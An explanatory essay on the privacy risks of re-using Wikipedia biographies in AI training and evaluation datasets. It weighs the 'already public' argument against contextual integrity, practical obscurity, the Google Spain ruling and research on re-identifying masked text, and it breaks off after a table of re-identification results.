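# Privacy and consent when encyclopedia text about real people is re-used in AI datasets

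## How articles about real people get from the encyclopedia into AI datasets

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written by volunteers, and more than two million of its English-language articles are about individual people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write from very large amounts of text, so companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems copy those articles in bulk. They do not ask the people in the articles first, usually on the grounds that the text is already public and one more copy adds little risk. How far that holds depends on what the articles contain, who appears in them, and what happens to the text before it reaches the dataset.

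Wikipedia had more than 66 million articles in 342 languages in December 2025, about 7 million of them in English, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. WikiProject Women in Red, a group of editors who write missing biographies of women, counted 2,135,812 English biographies on 20 June 2026. That was almost 16,000 more than in mid-March, an increase of about 160 a day. Over a million articles are about living people, according to Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons.

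Nearly everything in those articles is personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Public information counts too, so a politician's date of birth is personal data even if millions of people know it. A training dataset is text that a model learns from. An evaluation dataset is text and questions that people use to measure what a model can do. A dataset builder is anyone who collects, selects or publishes text for either purpose.

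### How a biography comes to exist

An editor who wants to add a biography to Wikipedia has to show that the person is "notable", meaning that reliable publications independent of the person, such as mainstream newspapers or academic journals, have given them significant coverage. Whether the person wants an article is not part of the test, and many people who pass it are not famous.

Once the article exists, almost anyone can change it. This openness led to the hoax that produced Wikipedia's present rules on living people. On 26 May 2005 an unregistered editor created an article on John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had worked for Attorney General Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The editor falsely wrote that Seigenthaler was linked to the murders of both Kennedy brothers and had lived in the Soviet Union for thirteen years. Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling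 of "early" but changed nothing else.

Seigenthaler heard about the page from a friend in September. A colleague pasted in his official biography. The next day, another editor removed it as a breach of copyright and replaced it with a short new text. The false versions stayed in the page's public history until October, when Seigenthaler contacted Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, and an administrator hid them. Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished Wikipedia's text but were outside its editors' control, went on showing the old article for about three weeks, until the new version reached them.

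The hoaxer did not stay anonymous either. The internet provider refused to name its customer without a court order, but a critic of Wikipedia traced the IP address recorded with the edit to a delivery company in Nashville. An operations manager there admitted in December that he had written the page as a joke. He lost his job but got it back after Seigenthaler spoke up for him.

Wales stopped unregistered users from creating new articles, and the policy on biographies of living persons followed on 17 December 2005. The May 2024 version covers every living person mentioned on any page, including the talk pages where editors discuss their work. Editors presume that anyone born in the past 115 years is alive unless a reliable source has confirmed the death. They must remove contentious claims that lack good sources immediately and without discussion, whether the claims are hostile or flattering.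 They may not take a home address or a date of birth from public records. Personal information must meet a standard "higher than mere existence of a reliable source", so editors may not include a fact about a living person in Wikipedia just because it is already public.

An editor who finds a telephone number in an article deletes it and then writes to the oversight team, a small group of trusted editors who can also hide it from the page's history. Administrators, who are experienced editors with extra powers, can delete whole articles, lock pages and block offenders. Anyone who wants deleted material restored has to justify it. But the English Wikipedia has only about 800 administrators, or one for every 2,000-plus biographies, and much of this work depends on somebody noticing the problem.

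### Who appears in the text

Copying affects three groups of people in different ways: biography subjects, who have their own articles; people mentioned in passing in an article about someone or something else; and the editors who wrote the text. Five invented people, all living, illustrate the differences.

A serving prime minister has a long article and hundreds of newspaper reports behind it. Editors may include a damaging allegation if it is relevant and several reliable outlets have documented it, even if the prime minister objects. A retired footballer who played in the lower leagues has a four-sentence article that gives his full name, date of birth, home town, clubs and later job. The encyclopedia's policy gives him more protection than the prime minister. Editors should cover only what made him notable, and if he objects to the date of birth, they should cut it down to the year.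 If he asks for the whole article to be deleted and the editors cannot agree, an administrator may delete it. To make these requests, he would have to know that the article exists and that the policy allows them.

The victim of a reported crime has no article of her own, but her name appears in the article about the crime because newspapers printed it at the time. Editors should be cautious about including such a name, particularly if few outlets published it or a court withheld it, and the policy warns them against prolonging the harm the offender began. The actor's young child appears in a single line of the actor's biography, under the heading "Personal life". Editors generally read the policy as a reason to remove the names of children who are not notable themselves, but the line stays until an editor removes it. A dataset builder who uses article titles to list the people in a corpus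 will miss both the victim and the child.

The fifth person edits under a pseudonym and works, among other things, on the prime minister's article. This editor could lose the separation between a username and a legal name. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, covered a proposal by Larry Sanger, who founded the site with Wales, that the holders of its most powerful roles should appear under their real, full names so that the public can hold them to account. Sanger added that he did not support exposing people who rely on their anonymity. Editors enter datasets differently from the people they write about. Devinney, Eklund and colleagues noted in *Developing a Multilingual Corpus of Wikipedia Biographies* (2023) that language researchers use Wikipedia's edit histories as well as its articles. An edit history records who changed what and when.

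### From live page to model

On the live site, the footballer's article has running text and an infobox, a side panel that lists facts such as birth date and clubs in fixed fields. Footnotes give the sources, and tags at the bottom sort the article into categories, including "Living people".

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, publishes dated, downloadable copies of the encyclopedia's text, called dumps. A free licence lets anyone copy and re-use that text, but it covers copyright, not whether the people described agreed to the re-use. If an editor corrects someone's date of birth after a dump is published, or an administrator deletes the article, the earlier version remains in every copy already downloaded. Wikipedia's removal tools affect only the live site and its history.

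A dataset builder then has to find the articles about people in the dump. Devinney and colleagues searched the source text for category tags such as "living people" and for tags that give years of birth and death. The Russian edition gets those categories automatically from Wikidata, a linked database of structured facts, so there they searched for the infobox line with the date of birth. They removed infoboxes, pictures, links and footnotes, and kept each article's title, running text and categories, along with the person's other names, which can include stage names and former names. This kind of cleaning is routine and makes sense for studying language, but it separates each claim from its source, which Wikipedia's editors rely on when they decide whether a claim about a living person may stay.

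Each dataset's filter determines which people it includes. Devinney and colleagues analysed only English articles with at least 1,000 characters of running text, and the footballer's four sentences probably fall short of that. He has a much better chance of being in WikiBio, the most widely re-used of these corpora, which has no minimum length. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, which took every article that had an infobox and was listed by WikiProject Biography, a group of volunteers who organise work on Wikipedia articles about people. The volunteers tag articles to see which ones need improving, and Lebret and colleagues used those tags to select articles for a machine-learning dataset.

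In the last step, Lebret and colleagues trained a model to write the first sentence of a biography from its infobox. The model estimates the probability of each next word from the words before it and the fields in the table, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real sentence more probable. It can also copy words from the table, such as a rare surname that is missing from its vocabulary. They used 80% of the biographies for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 10% for testing. If the footballer is in the training set, the model learns from his biography. If he is in the test set, which holds about 73,000 people, the researchers compare the sentence the model writes about him with the one on Wikipedia. The same file therefore serves as both a training dataset and an evaluation dataset.

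### The main biography corpora

Several later papers built on WikiBio. *Generating Descriptions from Structured Data Using a Bifocal Attention Mechanism* (2018) added French and German versions, made in the same way. In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) used the English original to test how well software can hide who a text is about. In *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision*, Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2022) had a similar aim and drew 553 biographies at random from WikiBio's test set for people to annotate by hand.

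| Corpus | Taken from | Text kept | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio (Lebret and colleagues) | English Wikipedia, September 2015 | Introduction and infobox | 728,321 |
| French and German versions of WikiBio | French and German Wikipedia | First sentence and infobox | About 170,000 and 50,000 |
| Multilingual corpus (Devinney and colleagues) | English, Russian, Swedish and Chinese dumps | Full running text, categories, other names | 1,219,516 English; 331,655 Russian; 107,868 Swedish; 92,540 Chinese |
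| Annotated sample (Papadopoulou and colleagues) | Test part of WikiBio | Introduction, with identifying terms marked | 553 |

All of these datasets are smaller than the pool of Wikipedia biographies they come from. On 23 May 2024, WikiProject Biography covered 2,010,125 articles, including some on groups with a substantial section about one member. Only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

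The annotated sample best shows how much a short biography reveals. Five annotators, four of them law students, marked the terms that could identify the person each text was about. They found 1,579 direct identifiers, such as full names, which single out one person on their own, and 6,281 quasi-identifiers, such as birth dates or home towns, which may identify someone in combination. The texts averaged about four sentences, the length of the footballer's article, and contained on average roughly three direct identifiers and eleven quasi-identifiers. The quasi-identifier count may be somewhat high, because Papadopoulou and colleagues noticed that the annotators tended to mask more than they needed to.

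These files also include people mentioned in passing. Lebret and colleagues explain their method with the infobox of an imaginary John Doe, and two of its six fields are "spouse" and "children". The actor's child could therefore be in WikiBio as an entry in a parent's table, even if the child does not appear in the running text.

WikiBio's source text dates from September 2015 and does not change when Wikipedia does. Lebret and colleagues found that their sample article, on the English scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, gave one birth month in the infobox and another in the first sentence, probably because someone had edited one and not the other. An editor can quickly fix that on the live page, but both dates remain in WikiBio. Answers.com dropped the false Seigenthaler article after three weeks because it took in a fresh copy. Researchers have a reason never to update a corpus this way,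 since others need the same text to compare their results with earlier ones.

### Wikipedia in general training data

Most of the text used to train a large language model comes from sources other than biography corpora. Developers start with enormous crawls of the web and add sources they consider good, which have long included Wikipedia. Pew Research Center lists the training of large language models among the site's present uses, and counted more than 88 billion page views by web crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors in 2025. English Wikipedia has just over 5 billion words. That is a small share of a training mix that may contain trillions, but it includes the full text of every English Wikipedia biography.

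The developers of most large commercial models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which edition of Wikipedia went into a model or how often the model was trained on it. A few open projects, such as Dolma from the research institute AI2, do publish theirs. It is safest to assume that a general-purpose model has trained on Wikipedia unless its developer says otherwise. Even a developer who leaves out Wikipedia's data dump will collect some of the same sentences from websites that copied them.

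Some developers filter Wikipedia out of part of their training text to keep test scores accurate, not to protect privacy. Many popular evaluation datasets come from Wikipedia, and a model trained on the source articles would get an inflated score. In that case, developers keep the footballer's article out of the training dataset so that they can use it in the test.

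## Does "already public" mean low risk?

People who use the footballer's article to train or test AI usually see no need to ask him. They tend to explain why in a sentence or two of a paper's ethics statement. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests what AI agents do when a stored fact has gone out of date, uses facts about real people, including their political parties, and says it adds "no information beyond what Wikidata already publishes". *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), which tests AI agents using discussions between Wikipedia editors, likewise says its dataset brings no exposure beyond what anyone can already find.

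Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The text is public.
2. The people in it are notable.
3. The encyclopedia's editors have already taken out the harmful detail.
4. Re-using the text exposes nothing new.
5. So re-use is low-risk.

The prime minister fits all four premises almost perfectly, but the footballer, the crime victim, the actor's child and the pseudonymous editor each fit only some of them.

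### What "low risk" has to mean

Risk depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how many people face it. The number of people matters a great deal here because the corpora are so large. Suppose, hypothetically, that copying the biographies of a million living people gives each a one-in-10,000 chance of real harm, such as a stalker finding a detail he would otherwise have missed. Each person could reasonably ignore a chance that small, but about a hundred people would be harmed. A dataset builder who writes "low risk" may be considering only the risk to each individual.

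Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that privacy risk is a continuum and should be measured as a change in probability, although people think of data as either leaked or safe. By this measure, a builder cannot show that copying a fact adds no risk just by pointing out that it was already public, since copying may still raise the probability of harm. A critic would need to show more than a name in a dataset, though, to establish that the probability rose by much.

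### Public to whom?

The best-known reply to the first premise is Zimmer (2010), *But the data is already public*, which discusses a dispute over Facebook data. In September 2008, sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of an entire class of about 1,640 students at an unnamed American college. Facebook and the college had given permission, but nobody had asked the students. Within days, Zimmer worked out from the published codebook and the researchers' own remarks that the college was Harvard. The team suspended access to the data in October.

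Jason Kaufman, who led the project, answered that the dataset contained "almost no information that isn't on Facebook". He also asked whether a researcher would need people's consent in advance to sit in a public square and take notes on their behaviour. Zimmer thought the comparison was false. Someone in a square sees whoever happens to be there, cannot watch everybody at once, and can judge little more than sex, age and ethnicity by eye. The sociologists had a list of names from the college and downloaded data on the whole class once a year, including home states, political views, sexual interests and friendships.

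The profiles were also not all public in the ordinary sense. Research assistants from the college downloaded them, so they could probably see profiles that students had opened only to other people at Harvard. According to the codebook, a profile counted as public or private based only on what the assistant who looked at it could see.

That last objection does not apply to Wikipedia, where articles have no privacy settings and can be read without logging in. Anyone can read the footballer's four sentences, so a defender can fairly say that they are public in a way the Harvard profiles never were. Zimmer's answer to the public square comparison applies much better. A dump gives its user every biography at once, in one format, while an observer in a square sees only the people who happen to be there that day.

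The premise also leaves out who made the text public. The prime minister chose a public career, and the editor chose to write in public under another name. The footballer played in front of crowds but had no say in whether he got an article. Newspapers published the victim's name, and the child did nothing to become public.

People may misjudge how much they have published, even when they published it themselves. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) discusses researchers who study a large online archive of scientific papers. Scientists who upload a paper know that it is public, but some do not realise that anyone can also download its source files. The 2026 paper recommends treating public availability as the starting point for ethical reasoning, then asking whether the new use fits the setting in which people shared the information. A Wikipedia editor could similarly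 have thought about what each edit says but very little about what ten years of time-stamped edits reveal together.

Kaufman also asked his critics what hackers would want with these people's Facebook information. Zimmer took this to mean that the team understood privacy purely as protection from harm. On an older view, which Zimmer traces to the legal scholar Edward Bloustein, taking personal information out of its setting and collecting it in a database is an affront to people's dignity even if nothing further happens to them. A violation is then certain, because it happens to everyone in the dataset when their information is copied, and only its seriousness varies from person to person. Copying the prime minister's election results hardly seems an affront. The case is stronger for the victim, because the dataset builder uses an account of the worst day of her life as sample text.

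### Contextual integrity

The most influential modern theory of privacy, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, centres on the question "Public to whom, and for what?" An older view, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares to closed curtains, treats whatever happens behind them as private and everything else as public. That view handles surveillance cameras poorly, because many people would object to a camera that followed them along the street all day, even though nobody there is behind a curtain.

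*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes another test. Gathering or sharing information must be appropriate to the context it came from and follow that context's norms of distribution. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell the patient's employer. On this account, even if many people already know a fact, passing it on can still violate privacy.

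The theory describes any flow of information by five elements. Cyffers lists them as the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, a legal duty or a sale). Changing any of them can make a proper flow improper. For example, Cyffers mentions contact details that someone disclosed in a patent and that a language model later brings up in a targeted advertisement.

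A newspaper may name a crime victim when it reports the court case. Wikipedia's editors then share her name with anyone who looks up the crime, but she can ask for it to be removed. A dataset builder passes the same name to people who want sentences for training a model, usually with no way for her to withdraw it. The information is the same each time, but the sender, the recipients and the terms have changed.

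Contextual integrity does not provide a rule for choosing between two norms from the same setting, and Wikipedia has two that conflict when its text about victims is used to train a model. Its free licence is meant to encourage distribution, which supports a company's use of the text for training. The editors accepted that licence, but the victims they wrote about did not. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, which is just as settled, editors should not prolong the harm to victims. Copying the text into a fixed corpus follows the licence, but the policy no longer governs the copy.

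*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) contains a deeper objection to relying on norms, which is that a theory built on established expectations cannot find fault with an established practice. If posting photographs online has become normal, the theory cannot fault it, even after new tools make old photographs dangerous. By the same reasoning, developers who have trained on Wikipedia for years could argue that training is now an ordinary use of it. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out the opposite problem, that some possible information flows have no norms, so sometimes there is no answer as to whether a flow is appropriate.

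Few people in the footballer's position know that the practice exists, so it seems a stretch to call it a shared norm. Still, contextual integrity is much more useful for identifying what changed between the article and the dataset than for judging whether the change is acceptable, so it won't settle the matter.

### Notable people

The second premise is true of biography subjects in the encyclopedia's sense of the word, which does not require them to hold power, seek attention, or currently interest the public.

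Dataset builders often include people far less known than those most readers would call public figures. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 4,016,647 people, living and dead, built to test and improve what AI models know about them. Each person needed a biography, birth date, nationality and birthplace on record, and at least one view of their English Wikipedia page in 2024. A living person could have met that last condition by viewing their own page. To write the test questions, the researchers divided people into three tiers by popularity and drew from each, including the least-read quarter. Obscurity was therefore a reason to include people, which makes scientific sense because the researchers wanted to know how models perform on obscure people. They found that accuracy depended strongly on popularity.

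The victim, the child and the editor are not notable even by Wikipedia's standard. The defender can fairly reply that such people take up a tiny part of the text and that no developer trains a model to learn about them, but a tiny part of a very large text can still include many people. If one in ten of Wikipedia's million-plus articles on living people named one relative or bystander who is not notable, the dataset would contain over 100,000 people who don't meet the condition that was supposed to justify including them. The ratio is hypothetical, but it doesn't seem high for articles that routinely have a section on personal life.

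The defender's second point can also work against the defence. If no one needs the child's name, a builder loses almost nothing by leaving it out.

### What the editors have already removed

The third premise has more support than critics sometimes acknowledge. Wikipedia's volunteers give articles about living people more attention than almost any other large body of text gets before it enters a dataset.

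A dump also preserves any errors that editors have not caught by the day someone makes it. This poses little risk to the prime minister, because many people watch that page, but far fewer people will notice a bad edit to the footballer's article.

The editors also considered only whether a fact belongs in an encyclopedia article about one person, and a politician's party obviously does. They did not consider whether it belongs in a table that lists the parties of many people, which is closer to what the *StaleBench* researchers made. *StaleBench* acknowledges that some legal regimes treat party membership as a special category of data, and defends its use because these were office-holders and candidates whose affiliations were on public record. That defense seems right for office-holders.

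Articles are the best-filtered part of Wikipedia, but dataset builders also use other parts. *Wiki-Talkie* draws on talk pages, which can contain harassment, quarrels and personal details that people reveal by accident, according to its ethics statement. Because the researchers could not rely on Wikipedia to have filtered this material, they replaced editors' own pages with neutral summaries and left out usernames and real names.

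### Nothing new

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, that copying adds nothing. If that were true, it would hardly matter that the victim is not notable or that the editors had missed something, because any harm would come from Wikipedia.

The classic objection is aggregation, in which scattered facts become more revealing when someone combines them. Nissenbaum (1998) made this part of her case for privacy in public places, writing that people can sew "worthless bits of information" into "assemblages that are rich in value". The footballer's birth date, home town, clubs and later job are each fairly harmless, but together they come close to what a bank asks for to verify a caller's identity.

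Wikipedia's editors have already collected the facts about a person from old match reports and put them on one page, so a dataset that copies a single article does not aggregate them further. But a dataset can also aggregate across people. Cekinmez and colleagues took tables that mentioned people, merged the rows by name, matched each person to a Wikidata entry, and added translated names and a year's page views. Wikipedia is designed for readers who already have a name and want to know about that person. A table also lets someone find everybody born in a certain town in a certain year, along with their occupations. Wikidata already allows such searches, so the added risk for biography subjects is modest.

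The added risk is larger for pseudonymous editors. *Wiki-Talkie* claims to introduce no new exposure, but it also concedes that collecting and structuring the discussions may make it easier to search for the people who wrote them. Someone motivated could identify an author from a distinctive phrase. The two statements are consistent only if exposure is all-or-nothing. If exposure is a matter of degree, making a search easier increases the risk because someone is more likely to try it.

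AI tools have made this kind of search easy even without a dataset. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, show a case in which ChatGPT's research mode found the name of a person's cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to the questions that websites ask before resetting a password. Such tools slightly strengthen the defender's case, because they can gather scattered facts from the live web and so have less need of a ready-made corpus. They also mean that people can no longer count on a passing mention staying unnoticed, which is bad for the victim and the child wherever the text is stored.

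### Practical obscurity

American judges call the protection that scattered records give "practical obscurity". The term became famous through a case in which journalists asked the FBI for the criminal record summary, or "rap sheet", of Charles Medico, an officer of a company with defence contracts. The police and courts had already disclosed the events on any such sheet, so the journalists argued that Medico's privacy interest in a federal summary was close to zero.

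In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as a "cramped notion of personal privacy". The justices saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. They wrote that a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". They adopted the government's phrase for what Medico stood to lose, the "practical obscurity" of the record. They also noted that the FBI kept its rap sheets until a person reached 80, so a computer could preserve information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before.

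The ruling has limits that matter for an encyclopedia. It interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law on access to US government records, and the justices said in a footnote that whether someone can sue over a publication is a separate question. The reasoning also doesn't protect everyone equally. Kenneth Starr, an appeal judge who had dissented in the lower court, thought there might be no public interest in the rap sheet of an inconspicuous neighbour and a great deal in that of a high official. That distinction would treat the footballer differently from the prime minister.

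In *Out of sight, out of bounds*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press complains of the ruling's far-reaching effects on access to documents. It describes how the Associated Press lost a lawsuit over a prisoner's clemency request because the government said it was protecting his privacy. Applying practical obscurity to datasets could likewise keep facts about powerful people out of reach.

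People named in Wikipedia differ in how much obscurity they have left to lose. A prime minister has none, and a footballer has very little, since a search for his name probably brings up the article first. A victim or child mentioned in an article about someone else has more, because a stranger would have to read that article to come across them. WikiBio removes that obstacle. A program can pull the "children" field out of every table in the file in a few seconds.

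The Supreme Court's remarks on the passage of time fit the victim best. In an earlier case, students had asked for summaries of disciplinary hearings that the US Air Force Academy had already posted on 40 noticeboards. The justices accepted that a former cadet kept a privacy interest in information that had once been public but might since have been "wholly forgotten". In 1989 they said the same must be true of an ordinary citizen. People in the victim's town may also have forgotten what happened to her long before anyone stops using a corpus that contains her name.

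### Google Spain

A European court came to a similar view in a case about a search engine. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of forced property sales to recover social security debts, one of which concerned Mario Costeja González. The notices later went online. In 2009 he asked the newspaper to remove them because he had long since settled the matter, but it refused on the ground that publication was legally justified (Human Rights Guide, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). He then went to Spain's data protection authority, which rejected his request about the newspaper's website but upheld the one about Google's search results (Digital Watch, *Google Spain SL and Google Inc. v. Agencia Española*).

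Google challenged the decision, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In May 2014 the court held, in *Judgment in Case C-131/12*, that a search engine operator is responsible for its own handling of personal data on pages that other people published. Under certain conditions, a person can therefore ask the operator to remove a link from the results for their name. The court treated the search engine's activity as an additional interference with privacy, beyond the newspaper's, because a search on a name brings together facts that would otherwise be hard to connect. If the person has a role in public life, the public's interest in the information can outweigh their privacy.

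This is a problem for the fourth premise. Google had added no facts to what *La Vanguardia* printed, all of it was already public, and the original publication could stay where it was. The judges still considered separately how the re-use affected the person. A dataset builder who copies Wikipedia is in roughly the same position as Google, with Wikipedia in place of the newspaper.

The analogy with Google is imperfect in a way that favours the dataset builder, because Google shows its results to anyone who types a name, while a training corpus is a large file that most people will never open. Whether this difference still holds after a model has been trained on the file depends on how often models repeat or distort information about people from their training data. An evaluation dataset is closer to a search engine even before any model is trained on it, because it consists of questions about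 named individuals with the answers attached.

### Safer than the open web

Defenders of encyclopedia text often reason that developers need text from somewhere, and that Wikipedia is surely a better choice than an indiscriminate crawl of the web. There is better evidence for this relative claim than for the separate claim that using Wikipedia is low-risk in itself.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) shows what a crawl can contain by auditing DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. In April 2025 the researchers took a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1%. About a fifth of the images were no longer available, but their captions were. The researchers used software to search the captions, and the words visible in the images, for names, identity numbers and similar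 details. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging random strings of digits as bank accounts, so they inspected flagged items by eye and counted only those they could confirm. They also checked 100,000 random entries with a second detection tool to look for faces that the makers' own face-blurring had missed.

| What Hong and colleagues looked for | Confirmed in the sample | Estimate for the whole collection |
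|---|---|---|
| Full name with sexual orientation | 22 | None given |
| Full name with religion | 42 | None given |
| Full name with race or ethnicity | 81 | None given |
| CVs and cover letters of people they could trace online | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces that the blurring missed | 854, among 100,000 entries | 100 to 119 million |

They also found credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. One caption named a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article, and probably did not expect it to become training data. The counts are mostly minimums, because the searches were in English and would have missed unusual phrasing.

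Wikipedia's policy would keep nearly all of this out. An editor who saw a credit card number in an article would delete it, and the first reviewer would reject a footballer's CV that included his phone number and his children's dates of birth. The relative claim therefore looks true for the kind of information involved.

This comparison needs some care because Hong and colleagues studied images with captions and did not run the same checks on encyclopedia text, so their figures can't show how much the risks differ. Personal data is also denser in biographies, which counts against treating them as lower risk. Hong and colleagues confirmed 142 captions or images in 12.8 million that linked a full name to one of three sensitive traits. Most entries in a web crawl are not about anyone in particular, whereas every line of a biography corpus is about a named person, and the annotated WikiBio sample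 showed how many identifying details even a short text holds. Each line is much less dangerous than a photographed passport, but every line carries some risk.

The comparison also assumes that the builder is choosing between the two sources. Developers of general models normally use both, and adding a cleaner source does not reduce the privacy risks of the other. A defender can still argue that Wikipedia adds little risk, at least for famous people. Hong and colleagues searched a sample of one-thousandth of the collection for the names of about 48,000 living celebrities with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, and found 45,829 of them. A model trained on the whole collection will have data about those people with or without Wikipedia. The footballer would not be on such a list, and Wikipedia may be the main source of data about him.

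### Low risk in absolute terms

However serious CommonPool's problems are, they cannot show how much risk Wikipedia text poses to the people it describes. That risk depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be and how many people it would affect, and it differs greatly among the five people.

Re-use adds almost no risk for the prime minister, because anyone who wants to do them harm has better sources. For the footballer, harm is probably both unlikely and minor, but hundreds of thousands of people are in his position, so if re-use causes small harms such as identity fraud, most of them will fall on people like him. The editor faces little risk until somebody wants to know who is behind the pseudonym, when an organised file of past discussions could make that much easier to find out.

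"Low risk" describes the victim and the child least well. The chance that a dataset leads anyone to them is small, but the harm could be severe. Neither did anything to attract attention, and the child may live with the record for 80 years. The dataset builder also has the least need to include them. Removing the names of everyone mentioned in passing would take very little text out of the corpus and address many of the worst cases, provided that readers could not identify those people from the remaining sentences.

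## When a person can be identified, and what removing names achieves

The footballer's article opens with his full name, so readers know who it is about. Most research on identifying people from text deals with records from which a hospital or court has removed the names, and with the risk that someone could restore them. Researchers call removing or masking identifying details de-identification, and working out afterwards who the text is about re-identification. An encyclopedia article in its ordinary form involves neither.

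Re-using encyclopedia text raises the question of whether people can be identified. Some dataset builders release biographies with the names masked, either to protect the people in them or to test masking software. Others use biographies with the names left in to build software that fills in masked details in other texts, such as court judgments. A pseudonymous editor has no named biography, but a collection of their edits and comments could help someone link the username to a legal name.

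### Which details identify a person

A direct identifier, such as a full name, identifies a person by itself, while quasi-identifiers, such as a birth year or a home town, do so only in combination. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite published estimates that 63% to 87% of people in the United States are unique by gender, full date of birth and postcode alone. They add that the distinction between the two types depends on the setting, since in a small enough group a date of birth identifies someone as well as a name does.

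People also disagree about which details identify someone. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) re-examines the 553 hand-annotated Wikipedia biographies, in which annotators had left 30% of the personal details unmasked as too unspecific to matter. In the 22 biographies where the researchers could compare more than one annotator's decisions, phrase-by-phrase agreement was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

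The usual measure of the risk from quasi-identifiers is k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed in 1998. A person is k-anonymous if at least k − 1 other people fit the same description. If k is 5, the text about the footballer must also fit at least four other men.

Suppose a builder masks his name but leaves the rest of his four sentences unchanged, and his country has 20,000 living men who once played in the lower leagues, with birth years spread evenly over 50 years. These numbers and the shares in the table are invented.

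| Detail left in the text | Share of players who fit | Players left |
|---|---|---|
| Played in the lower leagues | All | 20,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 50 | 400 |
| Home town | 1 in 40 | 10 |
| One of his clubs | 1 in 5 | 2 |
| Later job | 1 in 20 | Only him, with about a 1 in 10 chance of a second match |

A builder aiming for k = 5 could keep the year and the town but would have to mask the club and the job. The multiplication is exact only if the details are unrelated, but boys from a town are more likely to join its club, so the club rules out fewer people than the table shows.

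An exact date of birth alone would almost identify the footballer, because twenty thousand men born over fifty years average about one per day. When Wikipedia's editors shorten his date of birth to the year at his request, he shares the remaining detail with about 400 others.

Whether he can be identified also depends on whom he is compared with. If only 2,000 of these players have an article in the dataset, and someone knows that he is among them, his birth year and home town match one man instead of ten. Morris and colleagues found that, with their own method, the same text could need different masking depending on who else was in the file. K-anonymity also hides only which member of the group he is. If all ten men had been banned for match-fixing, anyone who knew he was one of the ten would know that he had been banned.

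### What masking hides in a biography

In 2022, Morris and colleagues tested how well masking conceals the people in WikiBio. They trained a neural network to match an article's introduction to the right infobox from the whole corpus, hiding random words during training so that it could handle masked text. With unmasked text, it picked the right person 99.6% of the time. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, about a quarter of all words, it was still right 80% of the time. When they instead masked every word that also appeared in the person's infobox, about a third of the text, it was right 32% of the time.

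The remaining clues were ones a human editor might never think to remove. The word "an" before a masked nationality suggested "American", and a pronoun ruled out half the candidates. The masks themselves were also clues, because masking a hockey team's name word by word shows how many words it has. A three-word name rules out the 20 National Hockey League teams with two-word names. To get the success rate below 1%, Morris and colleagues had to mask about 44% of the words, even with a method that chose each word by how much masking it hurt the matching network's performance.

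Masking names worked much better against weaker attempts at identification. An ordinary word-matching search found the right infobox for 75% of the unmasked texts and 4% of the texts with names masked. In a preliminary trial, human readers could identify hardly anyone, even from texts with few masks.

Even with the names removed, a Wikipedia biography can be traced to the original article by searching for a long phrase left intact, without a specially trained network, because such phrases rarely appear in more than one document. Lison and Anderson (2025) found in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* that 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases in 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights occurred in just one judgment.

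Lison and Anderson tested whether rewording breaks that link. They took 100,000 English Wikipedia biographies, masked the identifying details in 250 of them with a standard tool, and had a language model rewrite the masked texts. Ordinary rewriting left 49% of the revealing phrases in place. Giving the model a list of phrases to change cut this to 0.2%, but the biographies lost some of their meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the rewritten biographies scored 0.73 and the rewritten judgments 0.96. The rare phrases in a judgment are often turns of speech, which a model can rephrase, while those in a biography are often the names of clubs, places and works.

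Even with the thorough version, software that compares texts by meaning instead of wording still ranked the true original first in the vast majority of cases. Preventing this in the judgments would require blacking out about half the words. Lison and Anderson consider this the less pressing danger, because the comparison needs the full original text, which an outsider is unlikely to have. That is reasonable for hospital files, but not for Wikipedia, which anyone can download.

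Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how much difference having the original text makes. They masked the names, dates, places and similar details in 298 test biographies, then had a model try to restore the exact words, giving it more background text at each stage.

| What the software could consult | Masked details restored exactly |
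|---|---|
| Only the masked text | 6.3% |
| 4.7 million Wikipedia articles that are not biographies | 7.7% |
| The same, plus over two million biographies, but not the original | 9.8% |
| All of these and the original | 80% |

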